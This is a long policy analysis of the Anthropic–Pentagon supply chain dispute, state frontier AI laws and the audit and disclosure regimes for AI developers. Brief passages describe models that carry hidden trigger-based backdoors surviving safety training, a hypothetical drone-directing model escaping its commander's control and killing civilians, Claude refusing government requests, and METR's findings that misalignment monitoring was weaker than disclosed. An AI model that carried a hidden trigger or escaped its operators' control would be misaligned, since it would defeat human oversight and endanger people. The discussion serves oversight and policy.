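The D.C. Circuit saw the conflict as a contract dispute. According to National Law Review, the majority noted that Anthropic had argued for AI safety limits for years without retaliation, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company published such arguments. Judge Lin instead took the continued talks as a sign that the government was quietly pursuing a deal while making a public example of its critic.

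The timing fits both accounts. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract terms, which supports the D.C. Circuit's account. But news coverage of the dispute had begun weeks earlier, and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk. That makes it difficult to argue that publicity played no part.

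The breadth of the punishment is stronger evidence of retaliation. A dispute over military terms could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the housing finance agency had to stop too or why a defence contractor could not use Claude in an unrelated product. The government also told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed. She took this as an admission that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

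Judge Lin reviewed those broad measures, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion that could have followed from the contract dispute alone. This difference reduces the conflict between the rulings but does not remove it, because Judge Lin also found that retaliation motivated the section 3252 designation, which Hegseth signed on the same day as the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld.

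The disagreement over advance warning is similar. In *Hesai*, decided in August 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that the government must normally warn a company before labelling it a Chinese military company. Judge Lin relied on that case. In September the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly against Anthropic. Yet the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, so it is hard to see why it could not have given Anthropic 30 days to respond. The Pentagon's best answer is that it needed to immediately stop contractors from building new systems on Claude, even if the old ones took months to replace.

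### How much control does a vendor have?

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic answered with sworn statements from two senior employees, who said the company hands over a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and then cannot see users' requests, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each version before anyone uses it, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

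The government offered no evidence to the contrary. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim in his second statement, and the government eventually told Judge Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It also accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

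The remaining risk was that Anthropic would build something harmful into a model before delivering it. The D.C. Circuit judges had asked in their *Order* (2026) of 8 April whether the company could affect its models before or after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem. The refusals the government emphasised in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov.

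This risk is real. Anthropic's researchers showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a certain trigger, and that standard safety training may not remove the hidden behaviour. Ordinary tests could miss such a trigger. But the government gave Judge Lin no evidence that the Pentagon's tests were inadequate, and it did not claim to have found any tampering when it audited the Claude models it already had.

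The risk also applies to every developer. OpenAI has more control after delivery than Anthropic had, because it still runs the model that the Pentagon uses. The government can reply that OpenAI agreed to all lawful uses and so has less reason to interfere. That reply makes the case against Anthropic depend on trust, as Judge Lin concluded.

The government's argument is better without the accusation that Anthropic was planning sabotage. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if the vendor means well. A commander whose system won't carry out an order has the same problem whatever the developer's reasons. The Pentagon also had some reason to worry about delay. According to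 Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits.

That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. It is a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic from contractors' work, although the Pentagon may rely on systems that a contractor has built around Claude. Judge Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already appeared to address risky subcontractors and that Michael's memorandum had not raised this concern.

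### Why both rulings can stand

Judge Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and barred agencies from carrying out the two posts, but had no authority over the section 4713 exclusion. The D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion and left her injunction in place. Appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit, so the D.C. Circuit's reasoning does not bind it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* therefore advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement despite Anthropic's victory in California.

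The loss in California has limited practical effect on the Pentagon, which can continue to remove Claude and prohibit its use in defence work. It could also have stopped buying Claude without either designation, because Judge Lin's injunction allows it to end contracts lawfully and choose other suppliers.

Other agencies may use Claude because the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the whole government and Judge Lin's injunction stops agencies from enforcing Trump's order. She blocked the order because it was retaliatory and came without notice, but she rejected the claim that he had exceeded his constitutional powers over agencies. An agency could still drop Claude for ordinary reasons such as price. The agency's head could also make a separate finding under section 4713, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling has made such a finding easier to defend. A different part of FASCSA allows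 orders covering many agencies, but Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reported in the spring that the government had not issued one against Anthropic.

The government has acted inconsistently. Judge Lin cited April news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

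### What contractors can do

Contractors have the most difficult position. The ban reaches them through contract clauses, notices that name Anthropic, and requests to certify that they do not use its products. A standard clause prohibits excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract", and National Law Review notes that the meaning of this phrase is unclear. Suppose a company writes radar software for the Navy, sells a weather app to farmers and has a contract with the Energy Department:

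| How the company uses Claude | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| To write the Navy's radar software | Prohibited, once the Navy contract includes the ban |
| In the weather app | Allowed; Hegseth's post would have forbidden it |
| In its work for the Energy Department | Allowed, unless that contract or a new agency decision prohibits it |
| In a payroll system that covers all staff, including the radar engineers | Unclear |
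| Inside another company's office software, which the radar engineers also use | Unclear |

A contractor that answers a certification request incorrectly could face a claim under the False Claims Act. Some contractors may therefore remove Claude from all their work, which would give the Pentagon part of the wider boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

Evidence of this emerged even before the rulings. Anthropic told Judge Lin that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and that one partner had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. It estimated that the government's measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its later growth does not disprove this, because the March injunction had already blocked most of the measures.

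### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government filed its opposition on 18 November. A rehearing requires the votes of a majority of the court's active judges, and no decision was known by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

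If the court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally cancel the panel's judgment in the meantime. That alone would not lift the exclusion, because Hegseth's determination took effect without the court's approval and the judges refused to suspend it in April. Anthropic would have to ask again for a suspension or wait for a final ruling. If the court refuses to rehear the case, the company can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

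In the California case, the government appealed Judge Lin's temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, but both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule. No appeal of her August ruling was publicly known by early December. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment of this kind. It may see little reason to appeal while the D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work.

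## Do defence contracts conflict with AI safety laws?

A developer can usually both obey a state safety law and satisfy the Pentagon. The state laws mainly require disclosure. They address catastrophic risks, which have little to do with the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over. A conflict could arise if the Pentagon wanted a model without a safeguard that the developer had publicly promised to use. California's law has a clause for that situation, but New York's and Illinois's do not. No such conflict had become public by early December 2026.

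### The federal-contract clause in SB 53

California's SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation. The legislature put this clause among the act's closing provisions, separate from the developers' duties.

The words "to the extent" mean that the developer is exempt only from the conflicting duty. A developer that had to drop one safeguard would still have to publish its framework and report incidents. SB 53 does not define "strictly", but the word most naturally means that the developer cannot obey both the contract and the law. A clause allowing "any lawful use" probably would not meet that test by itself, because it concerns what the government may do with the model it receives and does not necessarily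 oblige the developer to remove anything. A clause requiring the developer to switch off a particular filter would be a strict conflict.

The clause also covers only contracts between the developer and the government. The Pentagon sometimes gets a model through another contractor, as it did with Claude, and the clause does not literally cover a developer's agreement with that contractor. But the contract does not have to be older than the law, so a developer could apparently free itself from part of SB 53 by signing a new contract that conflicts with it.

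The amended RAISE Act, contained in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), exempts only academic research at universities and a public research consortium called Empire AI. Illinois's SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act have no exception for federal contracts, and an agency cannot waive a federal statute by contract unless Congress allows it.

All four texts exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this exclusion among the amendments to SB 53. It covers what the government does with a model, but not everything that might follow from a government order. For example, a developer might build the Pentagon a version without safeguards, and thieves might steal it from the developer and use it to make a weapon. The theft is not federal activity, so the developer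 still has to manage that risk.

### An example: a version without the safeguard

Suppose a large developer's framework forbids deploying its best model without a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. Pentagon researchers working on defences against these weapons find that the filter also blocks legitimate questions, and they ask for a version without it.

If the researchers only want to test the model, there may be no problem. Under all four texts, a developer does not "deploy" a model by providing it mainly for evaluation, although the developer's own framework might use the word more broadly. If the researchers want the model for their daily work, the developer would be deploying it.

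| Law | Could the developer supply the version while its framework forbids this? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only if the federal contract specifically requires it | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No; the act has no exception for federal contracts | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes until 1 January 2028, when the framework duty begins; then no | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
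| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | No, once its framework duty begins | $1 million per violation per day |

The simplest solution is for the developer to change its framework, which the state laws allow at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The new version could allow vetted government researchers to use the model without the filter, in a secure facility that records every request. This might be a reasonable safety policy, because the danger of such a model depends partly on who can use it. The Pentagon would get its model, and the developer would comply with all three state laws.

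The FRONTIER Act could make this harder. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for frameworks, and if these included the filter, neither the developer nor the Pentagon could waive it.

A developer that wanted to keep the change secret could redact the exception to protect national security, but it would break the laws if its published framework still promised the filter on every deployed model.

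Google has reportedly accepted terms close to those in the example, agreeing to help adjust filters. If Google's framework relied on one of those filters, a request to weaken that filter could cause this conflict. OpenAI says it kept control of its safeguards, which would let it refuse such a request.

### Why limits on surveillance and weapons are different

Anthropic's two limits were in its usage policy, and a developer could normally drop similar limits without violating a state frontier law. Mass surveillance can do great harm, but it does not normally cause the mass casualties or vast property damage in a single incident that these laws cover. The laws also exclude lawful surveillance by the federal government.

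The definition of catastrophic risk covers killing without human oversight only if it would be a crime such as murder had a human done it. Lawful killing in war is not murder, so an autonomous weapon used lawfully in war falls outside the definition, even though it could easily kill more than 50 people. The exclusion for federal activity also applies.

The answer is less clear if the weapon malfunctions. Suppose a frontier model directing a group of drones stops obeying the human commander and kills 60 civilians. Under the laws, a model's escape from its user's control is a possible source of catastrophic risk. The Pentagon would probably argue that the whole operation was lawful federal activity, but a state could reply that nobody in the government chose the attack. The developer would be safer if it covered this risk in its framework.

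A company could also try to make a surveillance limit legally binding by putting it in its framework. But SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a court might decide that an unrelated promise was not part of it. And if the company later signed a federal contract that strictly conflicted with the promise, the promise would no longer be enforceable under SB 53.

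### Incidents and audits in classified work

The state laws have no special procedure for incidents involving classified information. Their redaction rules apply to documents that developers publish, not to the incident reports they send to the state. But federal law restricts who may receive classified information, and it would override a state's demand for such details.

A developer could often satisfy both the state and federal governments with a vague report. For example, it could report that a federal customer lost control of a frontier model on a certain date and that two people were injured. This would give the state the basic facts without describing the operation. If the operation's existence were secret, even this report might be illegal.

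A bigger problem is that the developer may never learn of an incident, in which case the reporting deadlines never start. Anthropic has said under oath that it cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, so it would depend on the Pentagon to tell it about an incident. OpenAI is more likely to find out because it has security-cleared staff involved in its classified work.

Even a new federal reporting system might not solve this. New York can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own, but they would have to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. That would be difficult if the report were classified.

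The state laws also require a transparency report when a developer first deploys a new frontier model, even if its only customer is secret. The developer can redact the report, but publishing it could still reveal that the model exists. The U.S. House of Representatives addressed this in the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer could delay publication while a deployment was confidential for security reasons, as long as it gave the report to the Under Secretary for AI Security by the time the deployment began.

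Illinois's auditors will face similar limits from 2028. SB 315 gives them access to unredacted documents, but a developer cannot grant an auditor a security clearance. An auditor without one might have to judge the developer's compliance without seeing its classified work.

The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. It lets developers impose security rules on their yearly auditors for national security reasons, but oddly, for the licensed verifiers that would examine the very largest developers, it mentions only trade secrets and confidential business information. A verifier would at least have to disclose any important limit on its access, so the public might learn that an assessment had left out military work.

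### What federal immunity adds

The Constitution also protects the federal government from state regulation. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland could not require a federal postal driver to hold a state driving licence. For the same reason, California could not order the Pentagon to keep a filter on a model.

Contractors have less protection from state law than the federal government does. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld state rules that made companies report the alcohol they shipped to military bases and label the bottles. The rules raised some suppliers' costs, but they did not regulate the military or single it out for worse treatment. The state frontier AI laws also apply to developers whether or not they work for the government, so the reporting duties in those laws would probably survive a similar challenge.

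A state has a weaker case when its law would override a federal decision. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court ruled that Arkansas could not punish a builder for working on an air force base without a state licence, because federal officials had decided that the builder was qualified. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not ban private immigration detention centres, because a ban would let the state control how the federal government detained people.

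A developer fined for supplying the version without the filter could rely on these cases. New York could answer that it had not prohibited that version and had no veto over the Pentagon's choice, because the developer had made the promise itself and could have changed it. That answer seems persuasive unless secrecy prevented the developer from changing its framework. New York would have more trouble if it tried to stop a developer from supplying the Pentagon for failing to file the state's disclosure statement, because that filing requirement would look much more like the licence in *Leslie Miller*.

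SB 53's clause therefore gives developers some protection that the Constitution might not, and they don't have to go to court to establish it. New York and Illinois could copy the clause, but developers could then avoid a safety promise by signing a contract.

A different rule applies to lawsuits for damages. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about but the government did not. A developer asked to remove a safeguard would therefore have good reason to warn the government in writing.

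### The Pentagon as customer and evaluator

The Pentagon buys frontier models, and one of its agencies, the NSA, decides which models are covered under Executive Order 14409. The Pentagon can therefore be negotiating a contract with a developer while helping to judge how dangerous that developer's next model is.

This could distort the evaluation. Officials might treat a model as more dangerous because its developer had refused the Pentagon's terms, or overlook a risk because the military wanted the model quickly. The NSA also has reasons to want models that are good at hacking, since it spies on foreign networks as well as helping to defend American ones. The overlap extends to individual officials. Emil Michael negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the risk memorandum about it, and is now also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

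The government has a good reason to use the NSA, because few civilian agencies know as much about cyberattacks and a separate evaluator would have to recruit the same scarce experts. The NSA's director must consult other officials, and CAISI reportedly has a role in the review. The NSA also began using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon was excluding the company, which suggests that the agency does not simply follow the Pentagon's position. No evidence has emerged that the NSA used an evaluation to pressure a supplier.

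But the threshold and the review framework are secret, so outsiders could not easily detect such pressure. The NSA lost trust over a similar conflict in 2013, when press reports suggested that it had put a hidden weakness into a method for generating random numbers that it had helped to make a federal standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology then advised people to stop using the method. Letting CAISI review the NSA's decisions, with full access to the classified tests, would reduce the risk without making them public.

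The FRONTIER Act would partly separate the roles by allowing only the Commerce Secretary to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Pentagon could not use such a finding to stop a developer from releasing a model. The wording is so broad that it might also prevent the Pentagon from ordering a supplier to withdraw a dangerous model from military systems. Congress probably did not intend that, and an exception for an agency's own purchases would remove the doubt.

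### Defence bills in Congress

Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, which makes it an attractive place for AI rules that might fail as separate bills. The AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, deal mainly with security. They require the Pentagon to develop standards for AI suppliers against dangers such as theft and tampering, and to put those standards into its purchasing rules. They also restrict the use of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and create a team to assess the models the Pentagon uses. The act is in force, but the standards bind suppliers only once they are in the purchasing rules and contracts. The act does not settle what happens when a contract conflicts with a state safety law.

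The dispute with Anthropic led Democratic senators to propose limits on the Pentagon. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported in March that Adam Schiff of California was considering adding his proposals to the next defence act. His Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do, according to Gizmodo. It would also require the military to keep detailed records of how it selected targets.

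Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island announced another bill in June. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require human oversight and a manual override until AI systems reach a set level of reliability. It would also ban the military from using AI for mass surveillance of people in the United States.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wrote the bill that deals most directly with suppliers. Her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026) says frontier AI contractors would have 72 hours to report security breaches, such as stolen model weights or poisoned training data, and seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model. They would report to the Pentagon, which can handle classified details and would then have seven days to tell Congress. Unlike the state laws, the bill as summarised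 would require contractors to report stolen weights even if no one is hurt.

The bill would also restrict the Pentagon's most sensitive uses of AI, which Senator Gillibrand's office defines as including cyber operations and intelligence support for lethal targeting. Defense One (2026) reports that these uses would need written approval from an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. The bill would generally prohibit domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as intercepting missiles.

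California might accept Gillibrand's reports in place of its own, because both of her deadlines are shorter than California's 15-day limit. New York and Illinois would have more reason to object to the seven-day deadline, since they allow only 72 hours.

The proposed bans would also narrow what an "any lawful use" clause permits. If Congress prohibited mass surveillance with AI, the clause would no longer cover it, and a developer would not need to negotiate a limit. Having Congress set the limit would answer the Pentagon's objection that private companies should not decide how the military uses its tools.

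None of the three bills was known to have passed either chamber by early December, and they will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them. The late push to add AI measures to the 2027 defence act reportedly concerned chip exports. The proposals may have a better chance of passing next year, when Democrats will control both chambers and Reed is in line to lead the Senate Armed Services Committee.

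### California's own purchasing order

California can also set terms as a customer. In March 2026, Governor Newsom signed an executive order that told state officials to recommend new certifications in which AI vendors would explain how they guard against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also told the state's information security chief to review federal supply chain risk designations, so that California could keep buying from a company if the state thought the designation was unjustified.

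The order does not limit what developers sell to the Pentagon, and a company could offer the two governments different versions of a model. But civilian federal agencies can ask vendors whether they changed a model to comply with another government's rules, so the company might still have to explain its changes.

The FRONTIER Act would preserve states' power over their own AI purchases, and Trump's order against state AI laws exempts such purchases from the preemption it asks Congress to enact. But in 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was really punishing them. California would risk a similar challenge if it boycotted developers for accepting the Pentagon's terms.

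Newsom's order calls for recommendations, so it does not impose the new certifications by itself. He leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can keep, change or revoke the order.

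## What kind of rules should frontier developers face?

The law could let frontier developers police themselves, or it could require them to publish how they handle risks, submit to independent audits, get the government's consent before releasing a model, or pay for the harm they cause. These options differ mainly in who judges whether a model is safe enough. They can also be combined. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would include disclosure, audits and an emergency power to halt a model. Evidence from 2026 suggests that disclosure is much more useful when outsiders can check it, but that those outsiders still depend heavily on the developers.

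### Self-policing

The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The case for this is that developers know their models better than any official and can change a safeguard within days, while a rule written this year may not suit next year's models. Developers also have their own reasons to be careful. A model going rogue is a business risk for its developer, as security company owner John Strand pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The White House Accord puts this approach in writing.

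Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would be too damaging. A developer bears all the losses from delaying its own model, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers that a careful company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he listed safety decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had models as capable as Mythos in February 2026 but waited until June to make them generally available. Its filters against biological weapons also block so many legitimate questions that competitors advertise their models as more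 permissive.

But Anthropic also dropped its promise to slow or stop development on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new safety policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Self-policing has produced real restraint, but nothing obliges a company to continue when restraint becomes a greater disadvantage. Amodei estimates that the Mythos delay used up much of a lead of several months. A company already behind might not have been willing to accept such a delay.

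### Mandatory disclosure

A disclosure law gives researchers, customers and investors the information to judge for themselves whether a model is safe enough, without requiring officials to decide. Complying costs little if a company already writes the documents. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois chose this approach. Anthropic supported SB 53 and says it argued for a stronger version. The company also risked relatively little, because it already published long safety reports and the law would make its rivals do the same.

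Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, published under the company's own safety policy, disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on some conversations with its contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious finding in the document. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap without the company's help, and they learned of it only four months after it had closed.

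The weakness of disclosure is that the company describes its own conduct, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a reassuring account is accurate or what the company left out.

### What METR could verify

METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has tested Anthropic's published claims with different amounts of access. Its October review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, partly because the models probably did not have strong hidden capabilities and because Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage from any undetected misalignment.

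*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

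The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. The reviewers still depended on Anthropic's own account of its systems, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither.

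METR got a much closer look in its next assessment, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The acceleration was visible in the unreleased models, but someone looking only at released models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

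The closer access also let METR check whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they had, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers about the redactions and how they affected the conclusions. With its closer access, METR could verify much more than the public could, but readers had to trust reasoning they could not check.

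### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, defends the FRONTIER Act's plan for licensed private verifiers, or IVOs. He argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date, while expert verifiers could adapt their tests as models change. King expects private firms to attract former AI company engineers and insurance specialists. These firms would compete on their records, and the Commerce Department could revoke their licences for biased or careless work. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such verifiers would examine.

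Under the bill, each developer would choose its own IVO. King argues that no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a developer might also avoid one known for finding problems.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' independence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that pollution auditors hired by the factories they inspected often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected polluted less. AI risks are harder to measure than factory emissions, so an auditor who depends on the developer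 for work would have even more room to be lenient.

Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but would prefer pooled or government funding, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria and says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

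METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest by relying on donations and refusing payment from developers, although they give METR free use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is still not independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Benton was about to join METR when he wrote about leaving Anthropic. *Mother Jones* notes that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board.

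Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have worked at or with the leading developers, so some personal ties are hard to avoid. METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier risk report, concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

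The best evidence that dependence affects evaluators' work comes from the evaluators. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they stood by their findings, but said they had drafted, edited and redacted the report partly out of fear that developers would be deterred from inviting outsiders after future incidents. A legal right of access would largely remove that fear, but licensing alone would not if the developer could still hire a different verifier next time.

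Industry groups have other objections. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, warned in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that audits could expose trade secrets. At the December panel in Washington that Keith covered, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. He has a point, since an auditor without a clear standard may repeat the company's own judgment. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen thinks private checks will also fail unless the government has enough staff to enforce them.

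### The terms for outside assessors

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". On 5 October, according to Reuters' unnamed sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Ten days later it announced its terms for METR, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

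| | METR at Anthropic | New evaluators at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with office space, company computers and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Still under discussion when Anthropic announced the Accenture deal | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Approval of reports | Not needed | Anthropic may comment on and approve them | Not needed, but OpenAI may ask for a delay |
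| Redactions | Limited to matters such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design | No general terms made public | Confidential information; assessors may disclose that OpenAI made major redactions |
| Answer to redactions | METR may object publicly | No general terms made public | Assessors keep control of their findings |

These terms are much better for the public than a secret consulting report, but the companies wrote or negotiated all of them and can change them. The team's small size is another limit. Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted by Global Security Mag, said six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

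### A power to block a release

An auditor who finds a serious danger can do little if the developer ignores the warning, so on 10 June Amodei proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models, much as it grounds unsafe aircraft (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026)). Qualified third parties would have to test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If the tests showed "unacceptable risks", the government could "block or deter deployment" (Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*).

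OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not stop a release, and that policymakers would still have to build most of the institutions the plan needed. Amodei's proposal also depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet. AI evaluators lack the decades of accident records and the agreed tests that aviation regulators have.

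A regulator that can block a product may still rely on the company's judgment of whether it is safe. The Federal Aviation Administration had to certify Boeing's 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, but it delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. Two 737 MAX crashes later killed 346 people. An AI regulator without its own experts could become just as dependent on the companies it regulates.

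Officials could also block a safe model by mistake or for political reasons. Two days after Amodei published his proposal, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 on evidence it disputed and under a standard the government had not published. The episode supports both sides, since it shows that officials can act within hours when they think a model is dangerous, and also why a developer would want a hearing and a published test.

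Amodei proposes combining the power with legal protections, and Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, whom Amodei answered at length, objected that the draft seems to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to stop any AI company's systems. thezvi considers the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Strict limits on the government would suit Anthropic, particularly as it prepares to go public. But its proposal would also subject it to mandatory tests, and Amodei writes that people attacked the company intensely for it. A temporary emergency power with a prompt hearing would address much of both sides' concern. Routine approval of every model would require far more agreement about what counts as safe.

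### Liability

If developers had to pay for the harm their models caused, they would have a reason to look for the best precautions, including ones no legislator had thought of. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making them strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Under his proposal, courts would also add punitive damages when a smaller accident revealed the risk of an accident too large for the company to pay for. That would answer the common objection that a bankrupt developer cannot compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

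CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) argues that the risk of lawsuits in a single state can keep companies from selling a whole category of useful AI tools there, and nationwide if insurers refuse to cover that risk. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957, it has required reactor operators to carry insurance but limited what they must pay after an accident. This helped the industry grow but left the public bearing some of the risk.

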